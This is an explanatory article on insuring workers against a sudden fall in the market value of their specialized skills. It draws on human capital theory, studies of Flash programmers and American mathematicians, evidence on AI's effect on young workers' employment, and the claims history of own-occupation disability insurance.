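# Insurance against sudden loss of value in specialized skills

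## What the loss is and why it is hard to insure

Insurance against sudden loss of value in specialized skills would pay a worker when the market value of their expertise falls, even if the worker has not fallen ill or lost a job. Economists have proposed such policies since at least the early 2000s, but no market for them existed when the coronavirus pandemic arrived, according to *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, an article on how governments might help create one. Workers instead have disability policies, job-loss cover and public programs for people who lose their jobs because of imports, plus some contracts and investments that might serve as substitutes.

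The asset at stake is specialized human capital, meaning skill and knowledge that earn a high wage in one occupation or field and much less outside it. An anaesthetist or a patent attorney may well hold more wealth in this form than in a house or a pension. Skill obsolescence here means that the market wage for a skill falls even though the worker can use it as well as before.

AI systems can now do a good deal of expert work. The best agents score 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, and 61.8% on accounting tasks, according to the *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards from Mercor, a company that builds such tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of only 12% in early November on a harder test spanning eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design.

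### Who owns a skill, and who bears its loss

The standard way of thinking about skill as an asset comes from the economist Gary Becker. His paper *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes general training from specific training. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms. For example, a doctor who interns at one hospital can use the skill at others. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a new employee learns how the company is organized.

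Whether training is general or specific determines who pays for a skill, and therefore who loses when its value drops. Rival hospitals would bid up a trained doctor's wage, so a hospital that paid for general training could not recoup the money. Trainees pay instead, by accepting low wages while they learn. In Becker's notation, the trainee's wage is W₀ = MP₀ − k, where MP₀ is what the trainee produces during training and k is the outlay on the training. After training, the worker collects the entire return. With specific training, the firm and the worker split both the cost and the return, since each would lose if the other ended the employment.

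Most professional expertise is general in Becker's sense, because many employers want it, but narrow, because they all want it for the same kind of work. An employer who has only paid the going rate each year has little invested in the skill and loses little when the rate falls, whereas the specialist has nearly everything invested in it.

Later research suggests that skills are tied more to the occupation than to the firm. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation is associated with wages 12% to 20% higher, other things equal. Once they accounted for occupational experience, time with a particular employer or in a particular industry had relatively little effect on wages. A specialist therefore loses fairly little in wages by changing employers but much more by leaving the occupation.

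How much a specialist loses depends on which occupation they move to. A carpenter keeps more skill by becoming a cabinet maker than by becoming a baker. Gathmann and Schönberg (2006), in *How General Is Specific Human Capital?*, matched German social security records from 1975 to 2001 with a survey of 19 tasks that people perform at work. In the simplest version of their model, each occupation puts some weight between 0 and 1 on analytical tasks and the rest on manual ones. The distance between two occupations is the difference between their analytical weights, and a worker who moves keeps a fraction of skill equal to one minus that distance. For example, a worker who moves from an occupation with an analytical weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of their skill.

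The German data supported the general idea. Skills were partly portable, and skill in particular tasks was the most important source of wage growth for university graduates. This is encouraging for a graduate whose occupation shrinks while similar ones prosper. It is less encouraging if a technology takes over the tasks themselves, because the most similar occupations use the same tasks.

A specialist cannot easily reduce this exposure in advance. The owner of an office building who fears for the neighborhood can sell a half share and buy something else, but human capital, Becker observed, "cannot be sold and is rather poor collateral on loans", and courts have frowned on contracts that even hint at involuntary servitude. Becker suspected that economists exaggerated the contrast with physical capital, since an eighteen-year-old buying machinery would struggle to borrow too. That point is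 about raising money at the start of a career, so it has little bearing on someone thirty years in, whose problem is having too much in one asset.

Foresight is not much help either. Becker quoted the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who said that almost a generation passes between choosing a skilled trade and getting its full rewards, and that unforeseeable changes may have transformed the trade by then.

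### Three losses that look alike

Displacement is the loss of a job for reasons other than the worker's own performance or choice. A surgeon whose hospital closes still has the skill, and if surgeons' pay has held up, a hospital across town may offer as much as the old one did. A surgeon disabled by a tremor can no longer operate, however high the fees for surgery. In skill obsolescence, the surgeon can operate as well as before and the hospital may still be open, but the fee for the operation has fallen by half.

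A standard wage equation, from which Gathmann and Schönberg also start, makes the separation precise. Leaving out the error term, it reads:

ln(wage) = P + b₁ × experience + b₂ × years in the occupation + b₃ × years in the firm

P stands for the price of the occupation's skills, and the other terms describe the worker. Displacement resets years in the firm to zero, and a change of occupation resets years in the occupation. Skill obsolescence lowers P without changing the other terms. Pay halves if P falls by ln 2, or about 0.69.

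Cedefop's *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), a briefing from the EU agency for vocational training, makes a similar distinction between physical obsolescence, in which abilities deteriorate, and economic obsolescence, in which a job no longer requires the skill or gives it less importance. Its pilot survey covered workers aged 30 to 55 in Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Finland. On average, 16% believed that technology or reorganization had made their skills outdated within the past two years. These are impressions, and the survey did not ask how the change had affected their pay, but all of these people still had jobs.

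The self-employed show most clearly how the price of a skill can fall without a layoff. A consultant who bills 1,200 hours a year at $200 an hour earns $240,000. If clients will now pay only $100 an hour, the same hours bring in $120,000. No employer has dismissed the consultant, and the loss probably didn't occur on any particular day. A job-loss policy therefore wouldn't pay, and neither would a disability policy, because the consultant can still work.

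Something like this has happened on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, though the evidence is more about hiring than income. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, as SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) recounts. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history, client ratings and other signs of skill together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Clients also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. These figures don't show what any one freelancer lost, though, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reported larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

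Employees can suffer the same loss more slowly, through frozen salaries and smaller bonuses. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) concedes in its *Economic Policy Framework* that people may keep their jobs while the work becomes less secure and pays less.

### The example specialist

A single hypothetical case lets readers compare very different remedies. A specialist aged 52 earns $240,000 a year. The skill loses value, and the specialist takes a job that pays $120,000 until retiring at 67. The loss is $120,000 a year for 15 years, or $1.8 million in all.

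Money due in 2040 is worth less than money today, so the sum needs discounting. At 3% a year, with each year's loss counted at the end of the year:

present value = $120,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.03 = $120,000 × 11.94 ≈ $1.43 million

The total depends somewhat on the rate, and at 5% it would be about $1.25 million. The timing of the loss matters more. Only about $230,000, or 16% of the total, falls in the first two years, so a program that replaced every lost dollar for two years would leave 84% of the loss uncovered.

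The calculation is deliberately simple. It uses pre-tax salaries, holds them constant in real terms, and ignores months without work and lost pension contributions. It also assumes that pay halves, which measured earnings losses may or may not support. The loss is $1.43 million whether the specialist is an employee who loses a job or a consultant whose fees fall, but the two would qualify for very different help. This sum is the benchmark for every arrangement considered below.

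### What goes wrong when someone tries to insure it

If the chance of such a loss were 1% a year, a policy that paid $1.43 million would cost the insurer about $14,300 a year in expected claims, or 6% of the specialist's salary. Many people might pay that, but the difficulty arises once the policy is on sale.

Moral hazard is the change in behaviour that insurance causes. If a policy covers half of any drop in pay, a specialist choosing between a demanding job at $150,000 and an easy one at $110,000 gives up only $20,000 by taking the easy one. The Yale economist Robert Shiller argued in a Taipei Times column (2006) that governments limit wage insurance to a few years partly for this reason. But Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, points out that moral hazard cannot fully explain a missing market. A worried worker values the first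 dollar of cover highly, and that dollar hardly changes anyone's behaviour, so at least a small policy ought to sell.

Adverse selection is the tendency of people who know they are at higher risk to buy more insurance. A radiologist who has seen an AI system succeed in a trial at their hospital will want cover sooner than one who has seen no such trial. Suppose half the applicants face a 1% risk and half a 5% risk, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. The break-even premium is then about $43,000, three times the cost of covering the safer applicants. If the safer applicants decline, only the riskier half remains, and the premium has to rise to nearly $72,000, or 30% of salary.

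Hendren found evidence of such private knowledge in US survey data. Workers' estimates of their chance of losing a job predicted actual job loss, even after adjusting for occupation, industry, wage, tenure and other facts an insurer could observe. Hendren concluded that private job-loss insurance would be unprofitable at any price. The study covered layoffs among employees but not the self-employed, so it does not settle whether people can foresee a fall in the price of their skill as well as they foresee layoffs. Someone who uses the new tools every day seems likely to have a fair idea of whether such a fall is coming.

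A common shock is an event that hits many insured people at once, so pooling their risks does not average out the losses. In a single year, one new AI model could cut the fees of every medical translator an insurer covers. House fires mostly happen separately, so premiums from all the homeowners can pay to rebuild the few homes that burn. Insuring several professions would help if AI affected them one at a time, but Anthropic describes AI as automating tasks in many occupations at once.

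To address moral hazard, Shiller proposed an index trigger, also called a parametric trigger, which ties payments to a published measure, such as average pay in an occupation, rather than to the individual's own loss. His "livelihood insurance" would pay when average income in the policyholder's occupation and region dropped substantially, and keep paying as long as the average stayed down. A review of Shiller's 2003 book in Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of an endodontist, a dentist who specializes in root canals. She would receive quarterly payments if average income in endodontics fell below a set level, whatever she earned herself, so she would gain nothing by working less.

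The drawback of this solution is basis risk, the gap between what an index or hedge pays and what the person lost. If average pay in the field falls by 10% while the example specialist's pay halves, a policy that applies the index to the old salary pays $24,000 against a loss of $120,000. The average might even rise if the worst-hit practitioners leave the field and are no longer counted. An index also doesn't solve the problem of common shocks, and may make it worse, because everyone with the same policy has a claim in the same quarter.

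Shiller also saw an advantage in premiums rising in endangered occupations, because this would discourage people from entering them. The information would help a student choosing a specialty, but a 52-year-old has already chosen, and by the time the premium is high enough to show the danger clearly, the cover may cost more than it is worth.

### What sets off payment

The available arrangements differ mainly in what triggers them. Own-occupation disability cover pays when illness or injury stops the insured from doing their own occupation, even if they could do another. Job-loss cover bought voluntarily requires a layoff, and Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US program of retraining and extended income support, requires official certification that trade displaced the worker. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. An income-share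 agreement (ISA) provides money or training upfront in return for a fixed percentage of later income for a set time, so the worker owes less if their income falls. A financial hedge pays when the price of some asset moves, while broader skills help only if another employer wants them. Public plans for workers displaced by AI use various triggers. Anthropic proposes the unemployment rate, which does not change when a consultant's fees fall by half, as the main trigger, with wages among the secondary signals.

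## What earnings records show when skills lose value

The example specialist loses half their pay by assumption. To judge whether real specialists lose that much, economists need records that follow the same people for years. They also need a comparison group, because pay in other lines of work changes too. The usual method takes two differences:

estimated effect = (change in affected workers' pay) − (change in similar workers' pay)

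If pay falls by 5% among workers whose skill lost value and rises by 10% among similar workers whose skill kept its value, the estimated loss is 15 percentage points, three times the fall in the first group's own pay. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan made this kind of comparison for displaced workers in 1993, and later studies of obsolete skills use much the same method.

Losing a job seems to reduce earnings much more than working in an occupation that is slowly shrinking. Horton and Tambe (2020) note in *The Death of a Technical Skill* that Per-Anders Edin and colleagues found surprisingly small falls in earnings in declining Swedish occupations, far smaller than those after displacement. A likely reason is that an occupation can shrink over thirty years mainly because its members retire and fewer young people join, so most of the people in it never have to leave it.

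Technical skills tend to lose value faster. Horton and Tambe also cite David Deming and Kadeem Noray, who found that the pay advantage of science and engineering degrees and jobs declines considerably over time because new technology makes older knowledge less valuable. That decline happens over a career, whereas the worry about AI is that a skill could lose most of its market within a few years. Something close to that happened to freelance programmers after 2010 and to some American mathematicians after 1992.

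### Flash programmers after 2010

Flash was a set of Adobe software tools for building games, advertisements and other interactive features on web pages. Even an experienced programmer needed months or years to master it. On April 29, 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter announcing that iPhones and iPads would not support it. On one large online marketplace for freelancers, the number of Flash job posts fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015.

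Horton and Tambe used that marketplace's records, including hours that freelancers logged with a digital punch clock. They matched 1,397 freelancers who had worked in Flash before the letter with 1,342 who had not but had similar pay, hours and experience. Relative to this comparison group, the Flash freelancers' average hourly wage did not fall, but their hours fell by about 10%. For someone who had worked only in Flash, the estimated drop in hours was about 20%, though this is partly an extrapolation, since the average Flash freelancer had spent only a quarter of their hours on it.

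These estimates leave out months in which a freelancer had no work, so they may understate the damage. However, the Flash freelancers were no more likely than the others to leave the marketplace. A loss of 10% to 20% would cost the example specialist $24,000 to $48,000 a year. Over 15 years at a 3% discount rate, the present value of that loss is $290,000 to $570,000, or 20% to 40% of the $1.43 million benchmark.

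Outcomes differed by age, however. Horton and Tambe divided the freelancers into thirds by years since leaving school. The oldest third suffered large declines in both wages and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained a little. The average freelancer had left school only about 14 years earlier, so few can have been as far into their careers as a 52-year-old.

Younger freelancers began to ask for more money for Flash work than for other work, presumably because it no longer taught them skills they could use later. The oldest freelancers did this much less. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, the published version of the study, suggest that employers might therefore match older workers with legacy technologies. This could suit both employers and older workers for a while, but it leaves those workers in the part of the market that is disappearing.

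Flash freelancers who also knew the programming languages C++ or Java earned more per hour after the letter than those who did not, and those who knew HTML5, the main successor to Flash, worked more hours. Freelancers whose listed skills were mostly Adobe products kept their hourly wage but worked fewer hours.

In 2017 Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 former Flash developers. Most had learned a new skill by taking paid projects in it, which they considered much more important than classes or books. Some had cut their rates to get the work. All of them were still active on the marketplace seven years after Jobs's letter, so the survey missed anyone who had given up.

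### Why the hourly wage held up

The price of Flash work did not fall when demand dropped by 80%, because the supply of Flash programmers shrank about as quickly. Freelancers began leaving while there were still plenty of Flash jobs, and newcomers learned other skills. Each job post drew roughly as many applicants as before, and the freelancers who stayed increased their Flash work from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

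Horton and Tambe explain this with a small model in which a career lasts two periods. An experienced worker produces 1 unit of output and a beginner produces y, which is less than 1. There are two skills, A and B, which pay the same at first. The market for B is so large that people arriving from A do not lower its wage. Then everyone learns that demand for A will fall in the next period and vanish in the one after.

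A beginner who chooses A now will have to start again in B later, and will never enjoy an experienced worker's pay. If employers still need some beginners in A, they have to compensate them for this, so the wage goes up:

wage in A = wage in B × [1 + β(1 − y)/y]

Here β is the weight a worker gives to next period's income. With y = 0.8 and β = 0.95, the wage in the dying skill rises by about 24%, and the experienced workers share in the increase.

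If demand falls further, employers no longer need any beginners in A. The experienced workers are in their last period, so they will accept anything that beats starting over in B. Their wage falls to that level:

wage in A = y × wage in B

An experienced worker loses 20% of their pay when y = 0.8 and half of it, like the example specialist, when y = 0.5. A larger fall in demand does not push the wage below this floor, because workers leave instead.

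The model is crude because it assumes, for instance, that employers buy a fixed amount of each skill whatever the price, and that nothing learned in A is useful in B. Flash experience did carry over to some extent, but Horton and Tambe estimate that the freelancers' wages in other work would have been about 39% higher if they had spent their Flash hours on that work instead. Still, the model is right about what matters most to an older specialist, which is how much they could earn in the next-best line of work.

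### American mathematicians after 1992

Flash programmers kept their hourly wage because other suppliers left. American mathematicians had the opposite problem after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades in near isolation and favored different fields from Americans. Between 1984 and 1989, they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, just over 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States. These 336 were exceptionally productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, against about 7 for the Americans already there. American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with this in mind, but those who worked on integral equations suddenly had formidable competitors, while statisticians had hardly any.

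Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared such people using the publication records of 29,392 American mathematicians. They calculated the correlation between the fields each mathematician had published in and the fields the Soviets had published in. A value of 1 means the same mix of fields, and 0 means no relation. They then examined how output changed after 1992 at different degrees of overlap.

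Complete overlap reduced a mathematician's output by about 0.13 papers a year compared with no overlap, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, roughly a third of the average American's output over the period. Few mathematicians lost this much, because few overlapped completely. Even among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation was 0.63. But the losses were at least as large 10 to 15 years after the émigrés arrived as in the early years.

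The effect on careers was harsher. Complete overlap raised the rate at which mathematicians permanently stopped publishing by about 50%. Most of the increase was among those in the first ten years after their first paper, whose rate tripled. For those with at least 20 years of experience, two of the three measures of overlap showed no clear effect, and the third showed a much smaller effect than for early-career mathematicians.

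Moves between universities followed a similar pattern. Younger mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to change institutions if their department hired an émigré, while older ones were no more likely to move. Mathematicians who left such departments went to institutions that had published, on average, 91% fewer papers.

Mathematicians who wrote papers with an émigré were an exception. Their output of highly cited papers did not fall, even if their field overlapped heavily with Soviet work. But these partnerships were not random, and the émigrés may have picked the strongest colleagues, so we can't conclude from this result that specialists should team up with whatever is competing with them.

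Borjas and Doran counted papers and tracked jobs, not salaries, so their study is better evidence of who is pushed out of a field than of how much money they lose. The results can't be converted into dollars because a professor whose papers attract less attention may earn the same as before, and someone who leaves research may earn more in another industry.

### Why the costs differed

Flash programmers could switch to other web technologies for which demand was growing, and a freelancer could try a new one on a short project without giving up Flash. Research posts in mathematics, by contrast, were nearly fixed in number. Departments that granted PhDs employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so an émigré who took a post usually took it from somebody else. In 1991, 12% of new American PhDs in mathematics were unemployed, an unprecedented rate.

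Each student who chose not to learn Flash also left more of the remaining work for people who already knew it. In mathematics, the new competitors were already experienced, so American students could not reduce their number by choosing another subject.

Older freelancers did worse than younger ones, probably because they had less time to recoup the cost of learning something new. Older mathematicians did better than younger ones, and the obvious explanation is tenure. Professors with permanent posts could keep them when more competitors entered their field, but those in temporary posts could not. The older mathematicians were therefore protected by their contracts rather than by the value of their skill. A self-employed consultant of 52 also has little time to recoup the cost of retraining, and has no permanent post.

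### Who has lost work to AI so far

AI has hurt beginners first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 through June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how much of each occupation's work language models could do.

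Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore employed about 19% fewer workers of this age than they would have if they had kept pace with the others.

Older workers show no such gap. The table compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using firms that appear in the data from 2018 onward. A gap of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

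| Age | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

Employment of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. The kind of AI use also seems to matter. Employment of young workers fell most where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where people mainly use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from long practice.

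Some critics dispute that AI is responsible. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed earlier overhiring by technology companies or distortions from remote work, according to Fortune (2026). Interest rates explain little, since adjusting for them leaves the gap for the youngest workers at about 18 points. Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Among occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap shrinks to about 9 points, and adjusting further for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

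That adjustment may remove some of the real effect, because the work language models do best is often graduates' work. The authors call their findings descriptive and acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had at times diverged before ChatGPT. Still, the shortfall kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. Anthropic also cites a 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory as evidence of weaker growth in entry-level jobs.

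At least one study gives established workers cause for concern. Hyman and co-authors (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with college degrees in California. The national payroll figures do not show this, but a national average could hide it.

The shortage of openings for beginners looks a little like the Flash market, where a lack of newcomers protected the people already there, but the resemblance may not last. Nobody replaced the young programmers who gave up Flash, whereas if firms stop hiring junior lawyers because AI drafts the contracts, the supply of contracts does not shrink. For a senior lawyer whose clients would accept an AI's draft, the situation is more like the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians, except that nobody knows how much more competition is coming.

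### Losses that payrolls miss

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of workers rather than base pay. This is mildly reassuring, but base pay excludes bonuses, and employers seldom cut salaries outright. A stable salary in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what the same person would be offered if they had to look for a job.

Research on individual tasks comes closer to measuring the price of a skill. Richardson and Wang (2026) used payroll data at ADP's research arm and Stanford to estimate how much each task added to or subtracted from pay in information technology jobs, after accounting for age, gender and employer. The data covered 7,000 workers and 25 activities, according to IT Brew's *Employers are paying less for certain IT tasks*. Routine tasks such as diagnosing equipment problems and setting up networks lost value between 2019–2022 and 2023–2025.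 Design and evaluation tasks were associated with higher pay.

One would expect this pattern if AI were lowering the price of particular skills. But the sample is small and selective, and Richardson and Wang call the work an early proof of concept. Comparing what a task was worth in two periods also cannot show what happened to individual technicians, who may have moved to better-paid tasks.

Payroll data omit people who have no employer to report their earnings, such as the consultant whose fees fall from $200 to $100 an hour. The ADP sample also leans toward larger firms and includes few with fewer than ten employees, so it provides little evidence about small practices. Freelance marketplace data cover some self-employed people, but only the income they earn through the marketplace. A Flash programmer who made up lost hours by working for a private client would look worse off than they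 were.

Job counts can miss a large loss even when they include the person who suffers it. Suppose the example specialist leaves an exposed occupation that paid $240,000 and takes a job in a less exposed one at $120,000. The count falls by one in the first occupation and rises by one in the second, so total employment does not change and the specialist's $1.43 million loss does not appear. Finding such losses requires records that track the same person's pay before the move and for long enough afterward to see whether it recovers. Not enough time has passed to collect such records for AI.

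Past episodes may also be a poor guide if AI moves faster or affects more skills at once. Most Flash job posts disappeared over about five years, and freelancers did not clearly shift their applications toward other skills until about eight months after Jobs's letter. They could wait because other programming work was plentiful and its price was not falling.

In Horton and Tambe's model, the wage in the fallback occupation, B, sets a floor under the wage in the specialist's occupation, A. If 80% of the skill carries over (y = 0.8), a specialist who earned $240,000 would fall back to $192,000. If AI also cut pay in B by 30%, the floor would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the old wage, or about $134,000. That is close to the example specialist's $120,000, even though most of the skill carried over.

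## Own-occupation disability insurance and its claims record

Disability insurance replaces part of a worker's income when illness or injury keeps them from working. Own-occupation cover is the closest thing available to insurance for a narrow skill. It does not cover a fall in the skill's price, but in the 1990s American insurers came to suspect that they had been paying for such losses too, because doctors' claims rose as their incomes fell.

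### How the contract works

The most important term in a disability policy is the definition of disability. The American Medical Association's guide *Evaluating a disability policy* describes the main versions. Any-occupation cover pays only if the insured cannot work in any occupation that suits their education, training and experience. Modified own-occupation cover pays if they cannot do their own occupation and are not working in another. True own-occupation cover, also called pure, pays the full benefit if they cannot do their own occupation, even while they earn a living in another.

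Some definitions take pay into account. Desjardins, a Canadian insurer, defines a replacement occupation as one that could pay at least 60% of the insured's previous income, so a job at half the old pay would not count. An occupation can qualify even if no such job is available where the insured lives.

In Standard Insurance Company's *Platinum Advantage for GME Annotated Sample Policy*, a contract for doctors in training, the basic policy is modified own-occupation, and a rider, or added clause, makes it true own-occupation. If a doctor practices only one specialty that the main certifying boards recognize, that specialty counts as the occupation. The rider applies the same rule to trial lawyers but to no other legal specialty, so a patent attorney would have to be unable to work as an attorney at all to qualify.

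Benefits begin on the 91st day of disability. They can continue to age 67 if the disability starts at 61 or younger, and for two to five years if it starts later. The 90-day waiting period works like the deductible on a car policy. Cox and Gustavson (1995), in *The Market Pricing of Disability Income Insurance for Individuals*, argue that a waiting period also limits adverse selection, because people who expect to claim will pay extra for a shorter one. They found a strong link between longer waits and lower prices in 1988, but longer waits also save the insurer money regardless of who buys the policy.

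In the sample contract, a 28-year-old woman pays $2,857 a year for a benefit of $5,000 a month, including several riders. The policy is noncancelable, so the insurer cannot change the terms or the premium before she turns 67. Under a guaranteed renewable policy, the insurer would have to keep her insured but could raise the premium for everyone in her risk class. An insurer that underprices a noncancelable policy may be unable to raise the premium for almost forty years.

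Insurers also limit the replacement rate, the benefit as a share of earnings, so that people are better off working. Employers' plans typically replaced 50% to 60% of pay in the late 1980s, according to *Disability Income Insurance and the Individual* (Cox, 1991). If the insured pays the premiums from taxed income, the benefit is tax-free, so a benefit of 60% of salary can replace much more than 60% of take-home pay.

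### A surgeon who can no longer operate

Suppose a 52-year-old surgeon earning $240,000 a year loses fine motor control and teaches anatomy for $120,000 a year until retiring at 67. The surgeon loses $1.43 million in present value, the same as the example specialist. The surgeon is insured for $12,000 a month, or 60% of salary, with a 90-day wait and benefits that rise with prices. The payout depends heavily on how the policy defines disability.

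| Definition of disability | Benefit per year while teaching | Present value to age 67 | Share of the $1.43 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True own-occupation | $144,000 | $1.68 million | 118% |
| Modified, with partial benefits | $72,000 | $0.84 million | 59% |
| Modified, without partial benefits | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Any occupation | $0 | $0 | 0% |

The second row uses Standard's formula for partial disability, which the insurance industry calls residual disability:

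monthly benefit = (income lost ÷ previous income) × full monthly benefit

The surgeon has lost half of their previous income, so they receive half of the $12,000. The last row applies if the insurer regards teaching as suitable work, which it would unless the policy had a pay threshold like Desjardins's.

With true own-occupation cover, the surgeon has $264,000 a year, more than before the illness. This leaves little financial reason to return to the operating room, but it preserves the reward for finding other work because teaching income does not reduce the benefit. With modified cover and partial benefits, the surgeon would have $144,000 a year without working and $192,000 by teaching, so the $120,000 teaching job would add only $48,000.

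The example specialist would get nothing from any of these policies, because the specialist is not ill or injured. Standard pays even partial benefits only for a loss of income "solely due to" an injury or sickness. Changing jobs may also weaken the cover, because Standard insures the occupation the person has when the disability begins. Once the specialist has settled into the $120,000 job, the policy covers the ability to do that job.

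### Better terms and lower prices

True own-occupation cover dates from the mid-1970s. Before then, own-occupation terms usually lasted two to five years and any-occupation terms followed, according to *Individual Disability Income Insurance in the United States* (Beal, 2006), a study note for trainee actuaries. Many in the business thought it reckless to extend the own-occupation period to age 65. Two specialist insurers, Paul Revere and Monarch, discouraged or refused sales of the new policies in the late 1970s. They lost market share and gave in by 1983.

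Competition intensified in the early 1980s, as life insurers looked for products more profitable than their usual ones. Sales of new policies grew by about 20% a year between 1980 and 1985. Insurers began to pay partial benefits without first requiring a period of total disability. They also raised benefits with inflation, and some offered lifetime benefits for sicknesses that began as late as age 60. Insurers also faced pressure to lower premiums.

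Doctors were the customers insurers wanted most. They earned enough to buy large policies, and they tended to keep working through illnesses that might have stopped other people. Some large insurers sold 30% to 40% of their new policies to medical workers.

Beal's figures for eight leading insurers show the results. The margin is profit before dividends and federal income tax, as a share of premiums on noncancelable policies. The Treasury yield indicates what insurers could earn by investing premiums.

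| Year | Margin | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| 1985 | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| 1986 | −2.1% | 7.7% |
| 1990 | −4.4% | 8.6% |
| 1993 | −8.6% | 5.9% |
| 1994 | −15.3% | 7.1% |
| 1995 | −14.7% | 6.6% |
| 1998 | −4.5% | 5.3% |
| 2000 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Elsewhere in the study note, Beal puts the 1994 and 1995 losses somewhat lower, at 11% to 12% of premiums. The yearly figures add up to a loss of about $2.1 billion for the eight insurers between 1986 and 1998.

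In 1993 Provident, which had led the market throughout the 1980s, added $420 million to its reserves for future claims. The following year UNUM added $200 million to its own, largely because of claims by doctors. Provident announced that same year that it would stop selling noncancelable policies with true own-occupation terms. Of the 70 insurers Beal tracked, 46 had left the market by 2005. Most that stayed still offered true own-occupation cover, but they restricted it, particularly for medical workers. They also raised doctors' premiums, dropped or cut back lifetime benefits and typically capped doctors' cover at $10,000 a month.

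### Did managed care drive doctors to claim?

Under managed care, health insurers control which treatments they pay for and limit patients' access to specialists. As managed care spread in the early 1990s, many specialists' incomes fell. Malpractice insurance was also becoming more expensive, and the Clinton administration was considering national health insurance. Beal argued in Health Watch (2008), an actuaries' newsletter, that many doctors who had been working with potentially disabling conditions then filed claims because they realized their policies would let them keep their standard of living.

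Doctors have more incentive to claim when their income falls, because the insurer cannot reduce the benefit under a noncancelable policy. A benefit of $144,000 a year is 60% of a $240,000 income, but 120% if the doctor's income falls to $120,000. Beal reports that many doctors' benefits had reached nearly 100% of their current income or more.

Partial benefits could strengthen the incentive. Under a common rule in the 1980s, the loss of income was measured against the insured's best two consecutive years out of the previous five, if these were better than the latest year. Suppose a doctor's income has recently fallen from $240,000 to $120,000 because of managed care, and back pain then reduces it to $90,000. The back pain has cost the doctor a quarter of current income, but under the rule the loss is measured from $240,000 and comes to 62.5%. The benefit is $90,000 a year, which brings the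 doctor's total income to $180,000. Most of that benefit makes up for the fall in the price of the doctor's work rather than for the back pain.

These policies could therefore insure the economic value of an occupation, at least for people with a medical condition to support a claim. It is harder to establish whether many doctors used them this way. The Society of Actuaries' *Report of the Individual Disability Experience Committee* (2011) analyzed data from twelve insurers with about 64% of the market. Relative to an older industry table, claim rates for medical workers rose from 1990 to 1994 and then fell moderately, while those for other professionals fell by 30% over the decade. Medical workers also stayed on claim longer. One would expect this pattern if something had gone wrong in medicine in particular, but the committee sorted claims by occupation and year and did not check whether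 claimants had lost income.

*Individual Disability Claim Incidence Trends, 1990–2006* (Beal 2018) compared each group's claims with that group's own average for the whole period, adjusting for age, sex and waiting period. A figure of 100 means that the group's claims, weighted by benefit size, matched its average.

| Occupations | 1990–94 | 1995–99 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 110 | 107 | 90 |
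| Other professional and white-collar | 127 | 102 | 88 |

In the early 1990s, claims by lawyers, executives and other professionals were further above their usual level than doctors' claims were. Managed care cannot explain this difference, but the recession at the time might. Medical workers' claims, however, stayed high in the late 1990s, when other professionals' claims had fallen by a fifth. Medical workers also had a higher usual level of claims. Over the whole period, insurers began paying about 9.6 new claims a year for every 1,000 medical policies, compared with 5.7 for every 1,000 policies held by other professionals, before adjusting for age or policy terms.

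The managed-care explanation also has a timing problem. The eight insurers started losing money in 1986, but Beal dates the surge in doctors' claims to around 1993, so other causes must account for at least the first several years of losses.

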